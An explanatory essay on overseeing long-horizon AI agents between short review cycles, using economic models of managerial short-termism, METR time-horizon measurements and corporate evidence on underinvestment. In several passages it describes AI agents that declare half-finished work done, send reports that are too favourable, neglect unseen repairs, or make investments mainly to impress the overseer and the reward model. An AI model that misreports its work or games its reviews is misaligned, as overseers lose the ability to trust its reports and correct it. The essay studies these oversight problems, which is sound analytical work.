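# Overseeing long-horizon AI plans when evaluation cycles are short

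## What makes a long plan hard to judge between short reviews?

Long-horizon oversight means approving, correcting or rewarding an AI agent before the results of its actions are known. Shareholders who judge a manager every quarter face a similar difficulty, and economists developed much of the relevant theory with managers in mind. With AI agents, the overseer's judgment can also be used in training and so change how the agent behaves later.

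An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. The software passes the model's output to tools such as a code editor or a database, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, calls this software the harness.

### Basic terms

The overseer, or reviewer, is the person, team or system that reviews the agent and decides whether to approve, reward or correct what it does. A plan is a course of action that runs over many steps. A step is a unit of action after which the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings. For example, the agent might edit a file, run the tests and get back a list of failures. The review cycle is the time from one review to the next.

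The horizon of an action is the time from the action to the results by which an overseer should judge it, so a single action can have a horizon of a year. Chen and colleagues instead count a task's horizon in steps, so a task with a thousand quick steps has a long horizon even if it ends within the hour.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent attempts a task, the training procedure scores the attempt with a number called a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring actions more likely. Sometimes an automatic check supplies the reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, usually by comparing two at a time. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

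The people whose verdicts determine the reward usually give them immediately, so the reward reflects what looked good to them at the time. That matches what turns out well only to the extent that they could foresee the outcome.

### A year of running a software service

Suppose a company has an agent run its booking system for medical clinics for a year. The head of engineering reviews the work once a month, then decides whether the agent keeps its permissions and whether to correct its priorities. If the company also trains the agent, it uses her verdict as the reward.

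The agent has to divide its effort between features that the overseer will see working at the next review, such as a calendar export that the clinics have asked for, and tests and repairs whose benefits appear months later. For example, if the agent repairs the backup procedure in January and the database first fails in July, the repair makes no visible difference until then. At each of the six or so reviews in between, the overseer can see that people use the calendar export but can't yet see any benefit from the backup repair.

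Even in July, the overseer may not be able to tell whether the repair was worthwhile. If it works, the service keeps running, but the service would also have kept running without it in a year when the database didn't fail. Much long-run work is hard to judge for this reason, since its benefit is that something doesn't happen. An agent rewarded at monthly reviews may neglect such work, or do too much of it to look prudent.

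### Is the plan good, is the agent following it, and is its report true?

A monthly review asks the overseer for three judgements, and she needs different evidence for each.

Whether the plan is good depends on the future. To judge a plan that devotes a third of the agent's effort to repairs, the overseer needs some estimate of how often databases fail and how much damage a failure does. Inspecting January's work can't fully provide that estimate.

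Reviewers can often tell whether the agent is currently following the plan from records such as the history of code changes, the log of commands, and the hours of computing time spent on each job. They still need to check, because Chen and colleagues list losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the original goal among the ways models fail on long tasks.

The agent usually writes the summary that the overseer reads, so the overseer must also judge whether that summary is true. Chen and colleagues also describe models that declare a half-finished job done. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, at OpenAI, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent can make such errors without intending to mislead, but one that gains from a good verdict also has an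 incentive to make its report too favorable.

Whether a plan is good, whether the agent is following it and whether its reports are accurate are separate questions. An agent can carry out a bad plan faithfully and describe it accurately, or drop a good plan in March and go on reporting progress. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the evidence on agents up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) count work as "verifiable" only if people can use evidence from outside the model's own account to check success, compliance with policy and important side effects. They found better evidence that agents could take a wider range of actions than evidence that anyone could verify the work in this sense.

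A long horizon makes all three judgements harder, though only the first, on the quality of the plan, directly concerns the future. The other two become harder because reviewers lose a check that quick results would have provided. If the agent falsely reports in January that it has repaired the backups, a database failure in February would expose the false report within weeks, but if the database doesn't fail until July, people will have spent half a year making decisions that rely on it.

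### Waiting for the results

The company cannot postpone judgement until the year is over, because in February it must either leave the agent in charge of the booking system or take it off. Leaving it there for lack of evidence is also a choice. Waiting is also impractical in training, since RL needs scores for a great many attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that RL has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

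Some harm also can't be undone by the time the plan is evaluated. Zhu and Cai contrast simulators, which an experimenter can reset, with live services, where one short command may affect a bank or a hospital. If the agent's shortcut leaks patient records in March, a poor evaluation in December may deter another leak but won't make those records private again.

Then there is the matter of tracing a late result back to its cause. A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose the year has $T = 250$ steps, one for each working day, and each step adds an independent amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the year's total value. The variance of the total is $T\sigma^2$, so any one step accounts for a 250th of the variation in what the overseer finally sees. Suppose also that one way of doing the January repair is better than another by $\sigma$. If the overseer has only yearly totals to go on,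 and wants the expected difference between the two versions to equal two standard errors, she needs $N$ years of service under each version, where

$$\sigma = 2\sqrt{\frac{2T\sigma^2}{N}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = 8T = 2000.$$

If the difference showed up in monthly totals, with about 21 steps each, roughly 170 months under each version would do.

The calculation applies to a training procedure that receives only a final score. An engineer investigating a particular outage can do much better, because she can read the logs and find the fault. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across the work they surveyed, where a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. Researchers have responded by building signals for individual steps.

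Finally, the agent being judged may no longer be in use when the result of its plan is known. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A company that started a year-long plan with the September model would have had a successor available after about two monthly reviews. The eventual result would still be evidence about the plan, since a backup procedure works or fails whichever model wrote it, but it would be much weaker evidence of how far to trust the new model. A new harness can also change behaviour even when the model stays the same. Zhu and Cai treat performance as a property of the whole configuration, including the tools and permissions.

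### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it under the name "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs an agent on the same tasks, six times each. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes. In its usual form, with human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

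$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days of skilled human labour. This was the limit of what the tasks could measure, and METR marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The horizon is much shorter when more reliability is required. In a sceptical essay of November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the same model's horizon was about 4 hours at 80% success.

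Such values are highly uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human timings and found that a plausible systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would shift doubling times by less than 10%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

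METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new evidence, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

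Success rates reported inside AI companies are lower than the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's own researchers used agents from March to October. Over that period, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

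Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap between his estimates and METR's arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, and an engineer who knows the code would finish sooner. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it, which seems right if his adjustments hold. The dispute matters little for the booking system, because all of these estimates fall between minutes and days, while the result of the backup repair won't be known for six months.

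### Task length is not how far ahead a plan reaches

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't measure how far ahead an action's effects reach. Repairing the backup procedure might take an engineer four hours and an agent one, but the repair won't be tested until July either way. A fault in the calendar export might take an engineer two days to fix, yet she would know within a minute whether the fix worked.

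The oversight problem can arise before agents can complete month-long tasks, because an agent that can do four-hour jobs can already make choices whose results appear many reviews later.

Progress on the benchmark also doesn't show whether agents make such choices well. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check at the end, so they exclude work whose success nobody can judge yet. Lee observes that tasks in real workplaces connect to other tasks, and that people may disagree about quality even after the work is complete. Marcus similarly complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer's actual job may involve overseeing projects that last months or years.

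A year of running the booking system does not fit neatly on METR's scale. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. Much of the agent's year is a similar series of separate customer requests. But a shortcut in January can make every later request slower to fulfil, and no score for a single request captures that effect.

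The amount of work in each review cycle is also growing. Infobae reported that in October 2026 each researcher at OpenAI ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times the figure for May. At that rate, a monthly review would have to cover about 170 working days of activity per researcher. OpenAI's researchers have supervised agents far more closely than once a month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported, from the company's figures for January to July, that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

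## Do short reviews make an agent invest too little or too much in the long run?

An agent that runs the booking system under monthly reviews has to choose how much effort to put into long-run work like the backup repair. It underinvests if it puts in less than would maximise the work's true value net of cost, and overinvests if it puts in more. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, showed that managers can err in either direction, depending on what investors can't see. Managers invest too little in long-run projects if investors can't see the amount invested, and too much if investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. Earlier economic work on managers under stock-market pressure had pointed to underinvestment, which is also the natural guess for short reviews.

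The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose objective depends partly on the overseer's assessment at the next review and partly on true long-run value. In symbols, the agent maximises

$$U = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)V,$$

where $A$ is the overseer's assessment of what the work is worth, $V$ is what it is really worth once all the results are in, and $\alpha$ is the review weight. At $\alpha = 0$ only the true value matters to the agent, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the next verdict does.

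### When the overseer can't see the amount

Take some invented numbers, in thousands of dollars. If the agent puts $x$ into tests and repairs, the company loses $x$ in visible output now, such as new features, and gains $20\sqrt{x}$ later. Because of the square root, each further unit helps less than the one before, so 25 units return 100 but 100 units return only 200. The net value is

$$V = 20\sqrt{x} - x.$$

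One more unit of investment returns $10/\sqrt{x}$ and costs 1, so the best investment is where $10/\sqrt{x} = 1$, at $x = 100$. This returns 200, for a net value of 100.

Now suppose the overseer sees the features but not $x$. She can't work back from output to $x$, because output also varies for other reasons, such as how hard that month's customer requests were. She has to guess how much the agent invested, and credits it with the future benefits of her guess, $\hat{x}$. On average her assessment is

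$$A = 20\sqrt{\hat{x}} - x.$$

The agent's real investment lowers $A$ by reducing visible output, but it can't raise $A$, because the overseer's guess doesn't respond to work she can't see. Putting $A$ and $V$ into the agent's objective gives

$$U = \alpha\, 20\sqrt{\hat{x}} + (1-\alpha)\,20\sqrt{x} - x.$$

The agent bears the whole cost of investing and gets only a share $1-\alpha$ of the benefit. It stops investing where $(1-\alpha)\,10/\sqrt{x} = 1$, so

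$$x = 100(1-\alpha)^2.$$

With a review weight of 0.5 the agent invests 25. That returns 100, and the net value falls from 100 to 75.

With a review weight of $\alpha$, the net value in this example is $100(1-\alpha^2)$. The loss is 1% at a weight of 0.1, 25% at 0.5, and 100% at 1. A small weight does little harm because the agent first drops the investments that were barely worth making.

### Why the distortion survives when nobody is fooled

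Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, identified the flaw in an argument that once led many economists to dismiss this worry. They argued that investors aren't stupid, so managers can't systematically fool the market and have nothing to gain by trying.

Suppose the overseer believes the agent invests 100. If the agent does invest 100, its objective is $100 + 100 - 100 = 100$. If it invests only 25, its objective is $100 + 50 - 25 = 125$, so it cuts back. The overseer then values the work at 175, although its true value is 75.

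After a year or two she learns how the agent behaves and expects it to invest 25, so her assessments are now correct on average. But the agent still has no reason to go back to 100. Investing 25 gives it $50 + 50 - 25 = 75$, and investing 100 would give it $50 + 100 - 100 = 50$, because she would blame the lower output on a bad month and give no credit for repairs she doesn't know about. Both sides would prefer the agent to invest 100 and the overseer to believe it. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because if the overseer did believe it, the agent would profit by cutting back.

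In Stein's own model, managers raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" an amount $b$ from next year's. They might, for instance, cancel a project that would have paid well. Next year's earnings then fall by $c(b)$. The first unit borrowed costs $1+r$, where $r$ is the investors' discount rate, and each further unit costs more because managers give up their least valuable projects first. The firm's true value is therefore highest when they borrow nothing. Managers expect to sell a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at today's price and hold the rest, so $\pi$ has the role of the review weight. They borrow until

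$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi a}{r}\right),$$

where $c'(b)$ is the cost next year of the last unit borrowed, and $a$ is the weight that investors give the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. If $\pi = 0$, the right-hand side is $1+r$ and managers borrow nothing. With invented values of $r = 0.1$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$, it is 7.7. Managers would give up as much as 7.70 dollars next year to report one more dollar this year.

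The size of that number comes mostly from $a$. Investors who treat this year's earnings as a guide to the future will extend one good year into a whole series of good years. If they gave the latest earnings no weight at all, the figure would fall from 7.7 to 2.2. Stein derives $a$ from the way earnings move. If $k$ is the variance of lasting changes in earnings divided by the variance of temporary ones, then

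$$a = \sqrt{k + \tfrac{k^2}{4}} - \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

Both $k$ and $a$ are near zero when temporary noise dominates, and $a$ is close to 1 when most changes last. In the booking system, an overseer who takes a productive January as proof that the agent is capable therefore gives it a stronger reason to inflate January's output than one who thinks the month was mostly luck.

Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, but Stein also warns that this doesn't show companies are investing enough. Managers who demand too high a return will propose only excellent projects, so the announcements are good news even though there are too few of them. The economist Michael Jensen had taken the price rises to mean that rational managers don't hold investment back to please the market. An overseer of the booking system could make a similar mistake. When the agent invests 25, the last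 unit returns 2 and the average unit returns 4. If she audited the repairs a year later, she would find that every one had returned at least twice what the agent put into it, and she might well admire the agent's judgement even though it should have invested four times as much.

### When the overseer sees the amount but not its productivity

Suppose the company starts logging how much computing and effort the agent puts into repairs, so the overseer sees $x$ exactly. If she also knows that an investment of $x$ returns $20\sqrt{x}$, her assessment equals the true value and the agent invests the undistorted amount, 100.

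But the agent has read all the code and may know better than she does how badly it needs repair. Suppose a weak repair project returns $20\sqrt{x}$ and a strong one returns $30\sqrt{x}$. For the strong project, one more unit returns $15/\sqrt{x}$, so the best investment is 225, which returns 450 for a net value of 225. The best investment for the weak project is still 100, with a net value of 100.

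If agents simply invested the best amount, the overseer could recognise a strong project by the figure of 225. An agent with a weak project could then invest 225 too. She would credit it with returns of 450 when the true returns were 300, and its objective would be

$$0.5 \times 450 + 0.5 \times 300 - 225 = 150,$$

against 100 for investing honestly. Copying pays, so 225 proves nothing.

An investment of $x$ is convincing only if an agent with a weak project wouldn't gain by matching it. That requires

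$$0.5 \times 30\sqrt{x} + 0.5 \times 20\sqrt{x} - x \le 100.$$

With $y = \sqrt{x}$ this becomes $y^2 - 25y + 100 \ge 0$, or $(y-5)(y-20) \ge 0$. So $y$ must be at most 5 or at least 20, and $x$ at most 25 or at least 400. An investment in either range would convince the overseer, but investing 25 in a strong project has a net value of 125, while investing 400 returns 600, a net value of 200.

The agent could also give up on convincing her. If she takes a strong project for a weak one, the agent's objective is $25\sqrt{x} - x$, which is never more than 156.25, so the agent does better by investing 400. That investment lowers the strong project's net value from 225 to 200, because the last 175 units return only 150.

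Economists call it signalling when an agent overinvests to prove that its project is strong. Signalling works because part of the agent's objective depends on true returns, so excess investment hurts it less when its project is strong. If the review weight $\alpha$ is low enough, no excess is needed. An agent with a weak project that invests 225 gets $75 + 150\alpha$, which is more than 100 only if $\alpha$ is above one sixth.

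| Review weight α | Hidden amount: investment | Net value | Visible amount, strong project: investment | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 225 | 225 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 94 | 269 | 223 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 44 | 538 | 158 |

As the weight on the verdict approaches 1, the strong project needs an investment of about 685, and its net value falls to 100, the same as the weak project's. At exactly 1, the agent cares only about the verdict, so overinvesting no longer deters an agent with a weak project more than one with a strong project, and investment can't signal which project the agent has. Spiegel and Wilkie (1996) similarly found that a regulated firm may be able to signal high future demand through investment only if its managers aren't too short-sighted.

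The overseer could instead cap investment. Almazan, Chen and Titman (2018) compare signalling with a commitment to a maximum investment that applies to every firm. A cap prevents excess investment, but it also stops anyone from using what the firm knows about its own prospects. Suppose half of the repair projects are strong and the overseer caps investment in each project at 156.25. Agents with either kind of project then invest up to the cap, and the average net value is 156.25. Signalling gives an average of 150 at a review weight of 0.5, which is slightly worse than the cap, but about 161.5 at a weight of 0.25, which is better.

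### Better monitoring can replace one error with the other

*Module 5*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), gives a rule of thumb. The manager tends to underinvest when the overseer can't see something the manager chooses, such as the amount invested, and to overinvest when she can't see something the manager knows but doesn't choose, such as how productive the project is.

Most real overseers lack both kinds of information. The company in the example knew neither how much effort its agent put into repairs nor how much the code needed them, and logging the effort revealed only the amount. Jiang illustrates this problem with a simplified version of a 2005 model by Kanodia, Singh and Spero. A manager invests $k$ at a cost of $k^2/2$. The investment returns $\theta k$ now and $g\theta k$ later, where $\theta$ is its productivity. The manager cares about current cash flow and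 the price that investors will pay for the later returns. The best investment is $(1+g)\theta$. If investors know $\theta$ but see only a noisy measure of $k$, the manager invests $\theta$. If they see $k$ perfectly but don't know $\theta$, the manager invests $(1+2g)\theta$.

Investment is too low by $g\theta$ in one case and too high by $g\theta$ in the other, and because costs are quadratic, both lose the same value, $(g\theta)^2/2$. A company that removed the noise but left productivity hidden could therefore end up with a distortion as large as one caused by noise alone. Kanodia and colleagues showed that when both problems are present, some noise in the measurement can increase value. A plausible reason is that noise makes a large investment less convincing, so managers gain less by exaggerating.

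Jiang's underinvestment result shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because in the model even very slight noise makes investors ignore the measurement entirely. They are certain what the manager will choose, so they attribute any difference between the measurement and that choice to noise. An overseer of a new AI agent is not certain what it will do, so she would sensibly give an imperfect log some weight.

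Holding people accountable for their reports has similarly mixed effects. *Investment and Financial Reporting with Two-Dimensional Information Asymmetry* (Cohn, 2014) presents a model in which making executives more accountable for the accuracy of financial reports generally reduces underinvestment but increases overinvestment. In this model, the best level of accountability is low enough that some misreporting continues.

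The period that investors' information covers matters as well as its quality. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) argue in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* that managers underinvest more when this period differs from the one in which the project pays off. By that reasoning, a more detailed monthly dashboard might do little to encourage a repair whose benefit appears in July.

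Signalling doesn't always lead to more investment, either. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who know whether a fall in their firm's value will last. Managers who know the fall is temporary cut investment to raise earnings, which signals financial strength. The strongest firms don't need to cut. After a bad month, an agent could similarly postpone repairs so that a quick recovery shows the trouble was temporary. Whether it invests too much or too little therefore depends on which visible action the overseer takes as a sign of strength. It has a reason to test too much if she admires thorough testing, and too little if she admires fast recovery.

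### Even an optimal contract can produce an excess

In a paper on corporate short-termism, Piccolo points out that the models of Stein and of Bebchuk and Stole are limited because they take managers' dependence on the share price as given. Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2019), in *Agency Conflicts and Short- vs. Long-Termism in Corporate Policies*, instead let a firm's owner design the best available contract. They found that this contract can lead to too much investment in the long run or in the short run.

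The manager in their model makes two hidden choices: how much to put into short-term investment, which raises current earnings, and how much to put into long-term investment, which makes the firm grow. The manager can keep part of the money meant for either, so the owner ties the manager's future pay to earnings and growth. The manager can't pay fines, so after enough bad luck the promised pay falls to zero and the owner has to end the contract and liquidate the firm at a loss. Stronger incentives make the promised pay swing more, which makes liquidation more likely. If only one of the two choices is hidden, the owner therefore chooses less investment than would be ideal with full information.

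When both are hidden, a further effect appears. If the firm grows unexpectedly, the manager's promised pay becomes smaller relative to the firm, so it motivates the manager less. Extra pay for growth offsets this. When promised pay is in a middle range, stronger growth incentives make the manager's stake less risky, so the owner wants more of them. In this model, stronger growth incentives come with more long-term investment, which can exceed the ideal amount. Overinvestment is more likely when earnings are volatile and, more surprisingly, when long-term investment is a fairly inefficient way to grow.

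Too much short-term investment can arise only if chance shocks to earnings and to growth are correlated. If the correlation is negative, this happens when the manager's stake is low and the firm is close to termination. In that case, higher earnings now help the firm avoid termination. The excess is small in Gryglewicz and colleagues' numerical example.

Very little in these models applies to an AI agent, which has no salary to lose and no share of a growing firm. But they do seem to give a reason not to conclude that an agent's incentives are badly designed just because it does more repairs than the ideal amount. That amount is what an overseer with full information would choose, and an overseer without full information may do best with a policy that misses it.

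### Discounting and the end of training

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent neglect the long run, even when no information is hidden. Training scores an action by the rewards that follow it, and often multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ reviews later by $d^k$, where the discount factor $d$ lies between 0 and 1. Developers discount rewards to keep the total finite when a task has no fixed end, and to make scores less noisy by giving less weight to distant rewards, which mostly have other causes.

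With a discount of 0.9 per review, a payoff 12 reviews away counts for $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$ of its value. Suppose the returns of $20\sqrt{x}$ arrive after a year of monthly reviews, and that the reward measures them perfectly. The highest-scoring amount maximises

$$0.28 \times 20\sqrt{x} - x,$$

which gives $x = 100 \times 0.28^2 \approx 8$. The true net value is then about 48, less than half of what the company could have had. The algebra is the same as for a hidden amount, with 0.28 in place of $1-\alpha$, so this discount does as much damage as a review weight of 0.72.

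Some discounting is reasonable, since a company may prefer money now to money next year. But a monthly discount factor of 0.9 amounts to an interest rate of about 250% a year. A company that discounts at 10% a year would need a factor of about 0.992.

Training ignores any benefit that arrives after the training horizon, the point at which a training attempt ends. If each attempt covers six reviews and the benefit of a repair arrives at the twelfth, every repair lowers the agent's score and its benefit is never counted, so the agent scores highest by investing nothing. Developers often train language models without discounting within an attempt, which makes the cutoff the main concern. They can add an estimate of later value at the cutoff, but errors in that estimate will distort the agent's incentives.

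These causes need different remedies, so it matters which one is at work. Logging the agent's effort would help an overseer who can't see how much it invests, but if the cause is a discount factor, the agent would still neglect the repairs even when the overseer could see it doing so.

### What the review weight means for an AI agent

Stein suggests that $\pi$ could stand for the chance of a takeover that forces managers to sell their shares, the firm's need to raise new money at the current share price, or a pay package that depends on that price.

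For an AI agent in training, the closest counterpart is the share of its reward that comes from verdicts given before the results are in. If a company trains the agent only on its overseer's monthly verdicts, the review weight is 1, and the agent in the example with a hidden amount would make no repairs. The weight falls if the company waits for the real results on some attempts and rewards the agent for those. Being able to change the weight gives the company one advantage over a firm's managers, who can't choose how likely a takeover is.

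The meaning of the review weight is less clear once training has ended. It might then reflect the chance that the company withdraws the agent before the results arrive. *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?* (Bebchuk and Levit, 2019) extends Stein's model to include shareholders' power to replace a manager. When they can more easily do so after the first results, the manager has more reason to boost those results by hidden means. Yet even long-term shareholders may not want to protect managers completely, because they would lose the ability to remove bad ones. An overseer who can revoke an agent's permissions every month faces the same trade-off, but only if the prospect of removal affects what the agent does. Managers care about being fired, but we shouldn't assume without evidence that an AI agent cares about being removed.

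### Where the comparison with managers fails

The economic models assume a manager who wants a high share price and works out how to get one. An AI agent gets its aims from training, and those aims might not include getting high reward or a good review.

The underinvestment result doesn't depend entirely on such aims, because the training procedure can itself favour lower investment. Suppose an agent begins by investing 100, with small variations between attempts, and the review weight in its reward is 0.5. An attempt that invests one unit less gains 1 in visible output and loses about 0.5 in weighted returns. Attempts with slightly less investment therefore score higher, and each update makes them more common, until average investment falls to 25. This can happen without the agent having any view of the overseer, but training must include choices of this kind that affect the reward. If the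 developers trained the agent on two-hour tasks and then gave it a year-long job, its behaviour would depend on how habits from short tasks carry over to long ones, which the economic models don't cover.

The models also assume an overseer who learns what to expect. In RLHF, developers may hold the reward model, which predicts people's judgements, fixed while they train the agent, so it won't adjust as the agent changes. If the amount invested is hidden, the reward model could continue to score the work as if the agent had invested 100 when it had invested only 25, and so overrate the work by 100 every time. If the amount is visible and the reward model has learned from earlier records that any project with an investment of 225 or more is strong, training would push agents with weak projects to invest 225, which cuts the projects' net value from 100 to 75. The waste in this case occurs in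 weak projects, whereas with an overseer who adjusts it occurs in strong ones.

An AI agent is easier to oversee than a manager in other respects. Stein's trap arises because the overseer must form her expectations without seeing what the agent chooses. A company can run copies of an agent on a recorded January, measure how much effort they put into repairs, and deploy exactly the version it tested. If the overseer's guess $\hat{x}$ then matches the version's true investment, a version that invests less also gets less credit. The objective becomes $20\sqrt{x} - x$ regardless of the review weight, so the developers' best choice is a version that invests 100. Bebchuk and Levit rely on a similar distinction. Managers can hide short-sighted actions from the market, but a change to the company's governance rules is public, so shareholders who vote for rules that encourage short-sightedness lower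 the price of their own shares.

Such tests are limited because an agent might behave differently on a recorded month than on a live service, and because a year of work will bring up situations that no recorded month contains. More fundamentally, running copies of the agent shows how much it invests but not what the investment is worth. A company can't rerun the next twelve months at the clinics to find out whether the database would have failed. It could ask another copy to estimate how badly the code needs repair, but a copy with the same training may exaggerate in the same way. Inspection therefore helps much more when the amount of investment is hidden than when its productivity is hidden. If Bebchuk and Stole's result holds for AI agents, a company that inspects its agent closely should worry less about missing repairs and more about repairs made mainly to impress the overseer.

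## Are these distortions seen in firms, in science and in AI agents?

Economists can rarely measure underinvestment directly, because they don't know how much a firm ought to have invested. They instead look for situations where managers face more short-term pressure than usual, and check whether investment falls. Several good studies suggest that it does. AI agents also neglect the future in experiments, but usually when no short-term evaluation gave them a reason to. Lack of skill is therefore a more likely cause than short-term pressure.

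### Companies near a profit target

Listed American companies regularly publish their profits, and the financial press compares the figures with analysts' forecasts. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, about 90% of managers reported pressure to meet these forecasts, and almost half said they would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss one. Terry (2022), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, cites these answers and looks for the same behaviour in company accounts.

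Far more firms land just above the forecast than just below it. If this were luck, the two groups should otherwise look alike. Terry compared them using about 11,000 annual records from some 1,500 mostly large US firms between 1990 and 2018. Spending on research and development (R&D) grew 4.4 percentage points less at firms that just met the forecast than at firms that just missed it. Patents at the firms that just met it also grew about 23 percentage points less over the next four years.

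Managers seem to cut the spending that most reduces published profit. US accounting rules require firms to subtract R&D from profit at once, but let them spread the cost of a machine over several years. Cutting R&D therefore raises this year's profit much more than cutting the same amount of spending on machines. For spending on machines and buildings, Terry found a difference of only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

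Chief executives and finance chiefs at firms that just met the target also earned 3.6% more than those at firms that just missed it. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, when the average departure rate was 12.3%.

Terry doesn't claim that meeting a target causes any of this. Strong firms can better afford a last-minute cut, so they are more common among those just above the target. The size of the cluster there is also a poor guide to the total damage. In Terry's model, profits cluster more tightly when managers know more about their final figures and can aim for the target more precisely. Similarly, if an AI agent keeps scoring just above the pass mark, its overseer learns that the agent can hit the mark, but not how much long-run work it gives up to do so.

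### Share sales and investors' forecasts

Other researchers study what happens when the pressure changes. Chief executives are often paid partly in shares that they can't sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". Around that date, today's share price matters more to them, much as if the review weight had risen. Edmans, Lewellen and Fang (2017) found that vesting shares lead chief executives to cut long-term investment and take actions that raise the share price in the short run. They interpret the effect as causal. Boards usually fix vesting dates years in advance, so a sudden shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the cuts.

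Dessaint and colleagues tested their prediction that firms invest more when investors' information covers the period in which projects pay off. They searched US company filings from 1994 to 2015 for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan", found planning horizons for 3,925 firms, and averaged them by industry. The average horizon was a little over four years. They measured investors' information by the share of the variation in later earnings that analysts' forecasts explained. That share was about 60% for forecasts one to two years ahead and 40% for longer ones.

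When longer-term forecasts improved by one standard deviation, firms with five-year projects raised investment relative to firms with one-year projects. The difference was about 22% of the standard deviation of investment within a firm. Better short-term forecasts shifted investment the other way, by 16% of that standard deviation. Both effects were stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current share price, and weaker where investors could more easily see investment. This fits the theory that firms underinvest most when investors can't see the investment.

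The sample is less informative than one would expect from the number of firms, because forecast quality has only one value per year for the whole market, and the data cover only about two decades. Another change in those years could explain the results, but it would have to affect firms with long and short projects differently, and in opposite directions for the two kinds of forecast.

None of these three studies tests for the overinvestment that Bebchuk and Stole predict when investors can see a project but not its quality. The evidence from firms is therefore much stronger for underinvestment than for overinvestment.

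### The dispute over corporate short-termism

Some scholars doubt that any of this does much harm. The economist Steven Kaplan has pointed out that critics have warned about short-termism for decades. If they had been right, American companies should by now be suffering from the investments they didn't make, yet profits have been high. The legal scholar Mark Roe adds that R&D spending in the US economy has risen. Bebchuk himself argued in a 2021 article, *Don't Let the Short-Termism Bogeyman Scare You*, that fear of short-termism is a bad reason to protect managers from their shareholders.

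National totals for profits and R&D are too coarse to reveal a moderate distortion from short-term incentives, though they can rule out a disastrous one. Terry estimates that the US economy would grow about 0.05 percentage points faster each year without these incentives, which adds up to 0.25% of output over five years. Nobody could see a change of that size in the totals.

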